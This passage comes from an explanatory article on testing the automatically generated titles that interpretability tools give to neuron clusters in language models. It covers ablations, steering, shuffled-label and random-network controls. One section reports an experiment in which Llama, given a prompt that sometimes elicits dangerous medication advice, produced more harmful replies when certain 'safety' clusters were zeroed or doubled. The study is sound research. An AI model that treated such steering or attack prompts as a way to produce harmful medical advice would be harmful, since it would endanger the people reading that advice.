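The titles aren't stable either. Cluster 0 is "western state capitals" in the paper's table of ablation results but "Montana capitals" in its list of descriptions. Cluster 51 is "not[Warwick geography]" in one place and "not[factual answers]" in the other, where "not" marks a cluster that suppresses something. The simplest explanation is that the team ran the summarizer twice. A user who saw only one version wouldn't know how differently the other described the same neurons.

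### Removing clusters in the state-capitals task

For the question about Dallas, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing the "capital city first token" cluster raised "Texas" to 93.4%, as if Llama had identified the state but not its capital. Both results fit the clusters' titles. Of the 25 clusters tested on this question, 21 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than two percentage points.

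The evidence is weaker for other states. On a question whose answer is Sacramento, zeroing the "Los Angeles California" cluster left the right answer at 89.1%. Zeroing clusters about unrelated places, such as "Las Vegas Nevada", left it at about 93 to 94%, so removing the cluster that should supply California lowered it by only four or five points more.

Removing "not[southern capitals]" apparently made "Atlanta" less likely on a question whose answer is Atlanta, the opposite of what the cluster's title implies. The probability of "Atlanta" was 26.6% without the cluster, and about 34% when the team zeroed clusters with no obvious connection to Georgia. (The paper doesn't give the figure without any ablation.) The title leaves out that the cluster also suppresses the names of southern states, which the longer output description correctly includes. Removing the cluster therefore raised the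 wrong answer "Georgia" more than "Atlanta".

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B, a larger model from Alibaba. Zeroing a cluster titled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1.0% on the Dallas question. In their text, they describe it as a broad cluster for capitals, which fits this result far better than the title does.

### Titles and effects in the medical-advice experiment

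Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt from earlier work that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice about taking medicine. They traced about 150 variants of it and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. Then, on the original prompt, they multiplied the activations of one cluster at a time by 0 or 2 and had Llama write 50 replies in each condition. Claude Haiku judged whether each reply was harmful and, separately, whether it was coherent.

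These are eight of the 20 clusters. The last column gives the correlation, across the variants, between a cluster's attribution and how often the variant produced harmful advice:

| Cluster title | Harmful when zeroed | Harmful when doubled | Incoherent when zeroed | Incoherent when doubled | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no steering) | 28% | 28% | 5% | 5% | – |
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% | 21% | 7% | −0.70 |
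| cautious medication hedging | 54% | 26% | 18% | 12% | −0.29 |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% | 0% | 16% | −0.57 |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% | 0% | 9% | −0.41 |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% | 12% | 10% | +0.24 |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% | 12% | 24% | +0.56 |
| advice safety refusal | 46% | 42% | 21% | 10% | +0.74 |
| medical advice refusal | 30% | 46% | 3% | 16% | +0.53 |

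If a title about safety describes what a cluster does, zeroing the cluster should make harmful replies more common and doubling it should make them rarer. "Pills safety redirect" clearly passes this test. Zeroing "Medication safety deflection" had the opposite effect, leaving no harmful replies among the 50. "Safety refusal trigger" also seems to fail, since doubling it more than doubled the harmful rate.

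Nine of the 20 titles mention safety, caution, refusal or disclaimers. Doubling the cluster raised the harmful rate in seven of those nine, and one of the two exceptions, "cautious medication hedging", differs from the unsteered rate by a single reply. A user who amplified these clusters to make the model safer would usually have made it more dangerous.

The paper titles one cluster "urgent medication reminders", but its text calls the cluster "medical pronouns" and adds that it seems to be responsible for following instructions in general.

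### Why the titles and effects disagree

Chance explains some of the smaller differences. With 50 replies, a rate of 28% has a standard error of about 6 points, so a rise to 38% is weak evidence of a real change. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a result of 0%, because if the true rate were still 28%, the probability of 50 harmless replies in a row would be less than one in ten million.

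Steering almost any cluster also seems to make harmful replies more common. Doubling raised the rate for 17 of the 20 clusters, with a median of 42%, and for half of the clusters both zeroing and doubling raised it. The 38% for doubling "medication safety deflection" is therefore about what any cluster would produce, and only the zeroing result is evidence against its title. Zeroing "unsafe pill advice framing" gave 56%, well above the median of 35% for zeroing. Arora and colleagues don't report steering random groups of neurons, which would have given a better baseline than the unsteered rate.

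Incoherent replies can't account for the main results. When the team zeroed "pills safety redirect", 21% of the replies were incoherent. Even if all of those also counted as harmful, about two thirds of the replies would still have been both readable and harmful. With "medication safety deflection" zeroed, no reply was incoherent. (The incoherence figures need some caution, because 50 replies can't produce an odd percentage such as 21%.)

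However, a coherent reply can still ignore the question. Claude Haiku checked only whether the text was readable English, so such a reply would count as both coherent and harmless. This may have happened with "urgent medication reminders", if those neurons really do help Llama follow instructions. It could also have happened with "medication safety deflection". Reading the 50 replies would show whether it did, but the paper doesn't include them.

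A cluster may also behave differently on the original prompt than on most of the variants. "Medication safety deflection" had a correlation of −0.57, so variants in which it contributed more tended to produce less harmful advice, as its title suggests. But this correlation could arise without the cluster affecting safety, for example if a certain phrase activates the cluster and separately makes Llama cautious. The intervention is better evidence of cause, but Arora and colleagues tried it on only one prompt, so neither result shows what the cluster does across all 150.

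For three of the clusters, the correlation also contradicts the title. "Advice safety refusal" had the highest correlation, at +0.74, so it contributed most to the prompts that worked best as attacks.

ADAG also traces attribution only to the first token of Llama's reply, whereas the judge in the experiment read the whole reply. A cluster that promotes a word such as "I" might get a title about refusals because refusals often begin with "I can't", but many harmful replies could also begin with "I".

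Finally, three words are often too few to distinguish what a cluster responds to from what it promotes. "Unsafe pill advice framing" could refer to neurons that make unsafe advice more likely, which the rise to 56% without them would contradict. It could equally refer to neurons that detect a dangerous request and help Llama refuse it, in which case the rise is expected. ADAG describes inputs and outputs separately, but the summarizer merges the descriptions into one phrase.

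### Names assigned by rule

A title doesn't have to come from a language model. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, a paper first posted in November 2025, use fixed rules. They work with transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B. For a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five related sentences, called probes, with a similar structure. The method records where each feature is most active in every probe and then assigns it one of four roles:

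- It fires on the same meaningful word each time, such as "Texas".
- It fires on several related words, such as "Edward", "Hopper" and "Nighthawks".
- It fires diffusely across the sentence.
- It fires on a function word such as "is" just before a meaningful word, which suggests that it helps to produce that word.

Each feature takes its name from the word it fires on or seems to promote, and features with the same role and name form a group. One feature was most active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it looked like a detector for that verb. In the probes it also fired on "the" and "as", each time right before "capital". Its name under the rules is "Say (capital)".

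Anyone can trace such a name back to the rule that produced it, which is impossible with a title written by Claude Opus. But the team adjusted the rules by hand on pilot examples and didn't measure how much the groups depend on the exact thresholds. The rules also rely on a list of English function words, and they produced incoherent results on a French prompt until the team added French function words.

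The main test is a swap. The team suppresses the groups for one entity, amplifies the groups for another, and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. With Dallas, Texas and Austin as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point, the results were:

| Features amplified for the target | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Rule-based groups | 40 |
| Groups made by hand | 38 |
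| Most influential features, whatever their name | 6 |
| Random features | 0 |

The names clearly carry information, since the most influential features did much worse. But the hand-made groups did nearly as well with only 21 features, compared with 458 in the rule-based groups for the same graph.

Across all 2,450 pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps succeeded, compared with 0.7% for random features. The 72.8% figure uses the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair and, where the standard steering strength failed, the best strength found by a search. Steering the city, state and capital groups together at the standard strength worked for 31.5% of pairs. Success varied by subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for the first names of painters, where random features succeeded 1.1% of the time.

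A post about the first version of the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, claimed better results than geometric clustering on interpretability measures. The 2026 paper does not compare its method with another automatic way of grouping.

Some failed swaps contradict the groups' names. The team tried to change an answer about Windows into one about Oculus, the virtual-reality headset maker, by amplifying the groups named after the company. Gemma's output then shifted towards "Rift", the name of the headset, while the founder's first name, "Palmer", remained unlikely. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the "company" groups represent the product, but warn that such after-the-fact explanations are only hypotheses.

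A successful swap shows that the features can push the model towards a new answer when amplified, sometimes as much as 20-fold. They may still have played little part in the original answer at their normal strength.

### Do groups based on descriptions do worse?

Patel and colleagues return to grouping features by text, as in Monitor, but include only features that strongly influence the answer. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, receives short descriptions of these features, the prompt, and the studied model's three most likely next tokens. It then groups the features and names each group, and it can leave features out.

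On 100 questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas" for the Dallas question, in 97 cases. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made it more likely. So groups formed from wording can also have the effects their names suggest, at least after a filter based on influence. However, this task is easy for the method because GPT-5 mini can link Dallas to Texas without the descriptions. It could therefore recognize the expected group, even though its instructions say to take names from the descriptions.

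The team also compared its groups with human ones on 15 other graphs. A language model read a summary of a group and had to pick out that group's member from ten feature descriptions. It chose correctly 81 to 83% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups of about the same size as the human ones, 67% for the human groups and 22% for random groups. Groups with similar descriptions have an advantage on this test, and GPT-5 mini grouped features by the similarity of their descriptions. When the model instead had to recognize the texts that activate a group, it scored around 82% for both GPT-5 mini's groups and the human ones.

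No study seems to have compared groups based on descriptions with groups based on effects using the same graphs and interventions. Groups based on effects have the clearest advantage in arithmetic. Patel and colleagues found their own titles for arithmetic too coarse to capture the structure that earlier research had established. ADAG, by contrast, found one cluster that contributes mainly when a sum is even and another that contributes mainly when the sum is close to 40 or 140.

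Even there, the titles were a poor guide to which clusters mattered for a particular sum. When Arora and colleagues asked Llama for 18 + 24, removing any single cluster didn't change its answer of 42. Removing the cluster titled "correct large addition" lowered the probability of 42 the most, to 70.3%, while removing most of the others left it above 90%.

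## How can a cluster summary be tested?

A cluster title such as "philosophical concepts, ethics, philosophers, theories" can support claims of very different strength. Dasdan and colleagues distinguish four things an audit of moral reasoning could measure: how many of the active neurons have ethics labels, how high those neurons rank, what the model recommends, and whether the neurons contribute to the recommendation. The size of a cluster is evidence only of how many neurons have such labels. The tests in this section start with the easiest, which needs only a reader's time, and end with interventions on the model, which are the only way to establish whether the neurons contribute to the recommendation.

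### Tracing a title back to its neurons

Transluce treats provenance as a design principle, meaning that a user should be able to trace a summary back to its neurons, and from their labels to the exemplars. For a cluster of 80 neurons, checking a random sample of 20 against the title is a reasonable start. If all 20 fit, it is unlikely that more than about 14% of the cluster doesn't.

Tracing a summary back to the neurons' full labels reveals words that changed meaning when GPT-4o mini shortened those labels, such as the adjective "patient" placed under a medical title. If the display includes the token where each neuron peaked, tracing also reveals neurons that peaked only after the model had given its verdict.

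Having a reader check the summary against the exemplars misses whatever the exemplars don't show, because the reader sees the same excerpts with extreme activations as the explainer did. Readers also find patterns too easily, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators sometimes did in random sentences. Mixing a few unrelated neurons into the sample, without telling the reader which they are, would show how readily the reader accepts neurons that don't fit the summary.

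### Comparing with matched prompts

A theme may appear in a summary whatever the user asks. To check, the user can run prompts with the same length and structure but without the theme. For the trolley question, one such prompt could ask whether to divert a runaway cart onto a track where it will smash one vase instead of five. If the ethics cluster is just as large for this prompt, the lives at stake in the trolley question didn't produce it.

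Dasdan and colleagues built matched sets of trolley questions, always with five lives against one, and compared them with 23 other moral questions and role-playing scenarios. Fifteen of the trolley questions varied the switching mechanism and 16 varied the identities of the people. In each set, neurons with ethics labels made up an average of 5.1% to 5.7% of the rows. But the first such neuron had a median position of 3 for the trolley questions and 9 for the others, a difference that a user who only counted neurons would have missed. All 54 prompts raised moral questions, so the comparison can't show whether 5% is more than an unrelated prompt, such as a request for a recipe, would produce.

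The comparison can reveal themes that are always present, but not wrong labels. If a neuron responds to the word "sacrifice" but is labeled as being about religion, it will drop out when the word is removed, which will seem to confirm the label. A single comparison is also noisy. Even a change of spacing altered the size of the railway cluster, so each prompt needs several replies.

### Random groups and shuffled labels

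Another control is to take surfaced neurons at random, in groups the size of real clusters, and have GPT-4o mini title and rate them with Monitor's prompt. If many random groups get a rating of 3 or lower, the rating means little for real clusters too. This takes only a few hundred short requests. The experiments with random gene sets had mixed results, and nobody seems to have published a trial with neurons.

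Passing this control wouldn't tell a user much about a particular title, because Monitor groups similar labels before sending them to GPT-4o mini. A harder control shuffles the labels among the neurons of each layer, so that every active neuron gets another neuron's label, and then repeats the grouping and naming. If a theme is just as large after shuffling, its size reflects how common its labels are overall. For the trolley question, the cluster of biblical references contained 82 of the 5,848 clustered neurons, or 1.4%. If 1.4% of all the labels that Monitor can display concern the Bible, shuffling would also give about 82 neurons with such labels. Anyone with Transluce's database could check that percentage by counting those labels.

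*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs such controls. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

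The paper gives a formula for the probability that a control would match the real result by chance:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (1 + number of controls)

If a theme has more neurons than it does in any of 20 shuffles, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is reasonable evidence for a theme the user chose in advance, but not for one the user noticed in a long list, because about 27 of the 575 clusters of an average question would pass at this level by chance. Correcting for this by dividing the usual limit of 0.05 by 575 would require at least 11,499 shuffles. That is feasible if a program counts labels containing certain keywords, but not if a language model has to name the clusters each time.

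Shuffling can't detect an error that many labels share. For example, the Bible-verse neurons from the question about 9.8 and 9.11 would probably pass a shuffling test even if their labels were wrong.

### Finding the intruder

An intruder test checks whether the members of a cluster share anything besides similarly worded labels. A judge, who can be a person or a language model, reads six excerpts. Five strongly activate members of the cluster, and one activates a neuron outside it. The judge has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right in about 5 of 30 rounds, so 20 correct answers would mean the members share something visible in the excerpts.

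The judge should read excerpts, not labels. Monitor has already grouped the labels by wording, so an intruder's label would be easy to spot even if every label were wrong. The intruder should also come from a related cluster, because a passage of computer code would stand out among five sermons for many reasons.

The test catches clusters whose members do unrelated things, but what the members have in common may not be what the title describes. For example, if five excerpts from a cluster titled "religious themes" are all in archaic English, the judge could spot a modern intruder by its language alone. Asking the judge to write a title before seeing GPT-4o mini's would help detect such a mismatch.

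Patel and colleagues provide the closest evidence that such tests work. Their language model matched members to their groups far more often for real groups than for random ones. No results seem to be available for Monitor's clusters.

### Scoring the title on new text

Transluce gives neuron labels a simulation score, and ADAG scores its longer cluster descriptions, but neither tool scores the titles. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a simple test that would suit the titles. For each feature, they collected 50 texts that activated it at varying strengths and 50 random texts that didn't. GPT-4o mini then sorted the texts into these two groups using only the feature's description. The score was the share it sorted correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

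For a cluster, the texts could be ones that activate many of its members. The title "healthcare, illness, medical treatment" would score poorly on the five neurons from the invented hospital drama, because it predicts activity on ordinary medical texts where most of them are inactive. The test therefore catches titles that are too broad, as well as labels that were wrong from the start. Scoring rival titles on the same texts makes the test more informative. If "religious themes" scores 0.70 and "archaic English" scores 0.85, the second title is better, although 0.70 might have looked acceptable on its own.

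Small differences between scores mean little without repeated runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a standard set of measures for sparse autoencoders and found that scores for the same autoencoder vary more between runs than researchers assume. Two of the measures failed several checks, and the paper advises against using them.

A good score also doesn't show how the neurons affect the output, or even whether their activity reflects anything the model learned in training.

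### How well random networks score

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its units shouldn't have interesting meanings. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether description scores reflect this. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions:

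- the normal trained model
- a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers
- a copy that kept only its trained token embeddings at the input and output
- the model as it was before training
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise for each token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then judged, from the description alone, whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. The random networks scored close to the trained ones, especially at larger sizes, while the control with noise scored near chance.

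One feature from the untrained network fires on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Its description begins "Nouns denoting people who train others". The describing model supplied that meaning, since the network only passed on which word it had received.

Heap and colleagues found that another measure, the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. This entropy is 0 if the feature fires on only one token and rises as its activity spreads over more. It increased in later layers of the trained models, while features in the random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. A Monitor user can roughly check this by seeing whether the neurons under a title about religion fire on many different religious words or mostly on one.

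This result comes from sparse autoencoder features in one family of models, so it may not carry over to Transluce's neuron labels. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. They don't claim that features of trained models are meaningless.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal values. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, probably because the words of a review already reveal much about whether it is positive. The same control can also support a claim, as it did when probes had to predict the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the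 later layers of a trained Pythia model did clearly better than probes on copies with random weights.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and restricted only the autoencoder, allowing each feature's direction to move only slightly from a random starting point. These features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a causal test of whether changing features could alter one fact about a city without altering others, the restricted features scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

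This is less damaging than it sounds because the limit still let a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. The tests do respond to randomness, but only when there is a lot of it. When the directions stayed completely random, the causal score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

Some measures do better at distinguishing trained autoencoders from controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders for images with an untrained one and with random activations. One measure, TAPAScore, fell almost to zero in both controls. A similar measure for Monitor would need texts in which people had marked the religious passages.

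Nobody seems to have run Monitor's full procedure on a Llama with randomized weights. At Transluce's price of 4.6 cents per neuron, labeling 5,000 of its neurons would cost about $230. If the trolley conversation still produced clusters about trains and ethics in the randomized model, the clusters' titles would reflect the words in the conversation, not what Llama had learned to do with them.

### Ablation against matched groups

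To find out whether a cluster affects the answer, a researcher has to change its activity. A fair test would have four steps:

1. Write down how the output should change if the title is right.
2. For each neuron in the cluster, choose another from the same layer that is about as active on the same part of the conversation but has an unrelated label. These form one control group.
3. Repeat this until there are at least 20 control groups.
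4. Set the cluster and each control group to zero in turn, on prompts that played no part in choosing the cluster, and compare the changes.

Equal size matters because zeroing more neurons removes more activity, whatever those neurons do. Five of the clusters in Arora and colleagues' medical-advice experiment ranged from 13 to 51 neurons, so their effects aren't directly comparable. Equal activity matters for the same reason, and neurons drawn at random, like those in Transluce's test on decimals, aren't matched for activity. Testing on new prompts helps show whether a cluster fits only the examples on which the researcher found it.

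Steering a cluster in both directions adds evidence. Arora and colleagues found a cluster that fires on the word "ridiculous" in the prompt about pills. Zeroing it reduced harmful replies from 28% to 12%, and doubling it raised them to 90%. Steering that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to shift the rate in opposite directions.

Ablation can miss a cause when another part of the model can produce the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example with two units, A and B, which both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. When the input is 1, setting just one unit to zero doesn't change the output, because the other unit is still 1. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But when the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1. If a cluster fails an ablation test, researchers should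 therefore also test it by raising its activity.

A large effect doesn't prove the title either, since a rival title may explain it just as well.

Liu and Deng compared single features with similar ones in this way. No published study seems to have compared whole clusters with others of equal size and equal activity on new prompts.

### Testing a cluster titled "religious themes"

Suppose Llama recommends pulling the lever in the trolley problem, and Monitor displays a cluster of 60 neurons titled "religious themes". The prompt doesn't mention religion. A user concludes that the dilemma evoked religious ideas and that these ideas influenced the recommendation. Ablation tests the claim about influence, and the tests in the other rows check whether the dilemma evoked religious ideas.

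| Test | Would support the claim | Would weaken it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Members fire on varied religious ideas before the verdict | Most members peak after the verdict | Members fire on "sacrifice" in any context, including chess |
| Matched prompts | The cluster nearly vanishes when only vases are at risk | It shrinks by no more than it varies between replies | It is just as large for the vases |
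| Shuffled labels | All 20 shuffles give fewer than 60 religious labels | A few shuffles give 60 or more | A typical shuffle gives about 60 |
| Intruder test | The judge finds 20 of 30 intruders | The judge finds 9 | The judge finds 5, as expected from guessing |
| Title score | 0.85, above every rival title | "Loss and sacrifice" scores as well | About 0.5 |
| Ablation | The recommendation changes more than with any control group | Several control groups have a similar effect | The effect is no larger than for a typical control group, and raising the activity does nothing either |

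The results may well be mixed. If the cluster passes every test except ablation, the title is a fair description of what was active, but there is no evidence that those neurons affected the recommendation. If ablation has a large effect but the title scores 0.5, the neurons affect the recommendation but the title is wrong. If the cluster is just as large for the vases but ablation still changes the answer, the neurons may be part of how Llama answers any question about a choice, not just the trolley problem.

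### Changes to the display

Transluce's position is that Monitor presents information and leaves the hypotheses to the user. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its demands, because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses and not to test them. This is a fair defence of displaying untested titles. It is less convincing when the title itself suggests a hypothesis, as "religious themes" does, and the user lacks the information to question it. Several changes would supply some of that information:

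- Monitor could display beside each count how many neurons the same theme usually has on other prompts, such as "60 neurons, usually 50 to 70".
- It could list the most active neurons that didn't reach any cluster, so that users can see what the titles leave out.
- The prompt for GPT-4o mini could explicitly allow it to leave a cluster unnamed, as GPT-4 did with most random gene sets.
- Each cluster could have two or three rival titles, with their scores on new text.

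The case for rival titles follows from the broader argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that when several explanations fit the evidence equally well, a method should report all of them rather than pick one arbitrarily.

The gene studies provide evidence on declining, but the other proposals are untested. Showing three titles for each of 575 clusters would also give the user 1,725 phrases to read, though summaries are meant to save reading. Monitor could avoid this by showing the rival titles only when a user opens a cluster. A trial could replace some titles with false ones and give two groups of users the same conversations, one with the current display and one with the new one. It would then count how many false titles each group notices.
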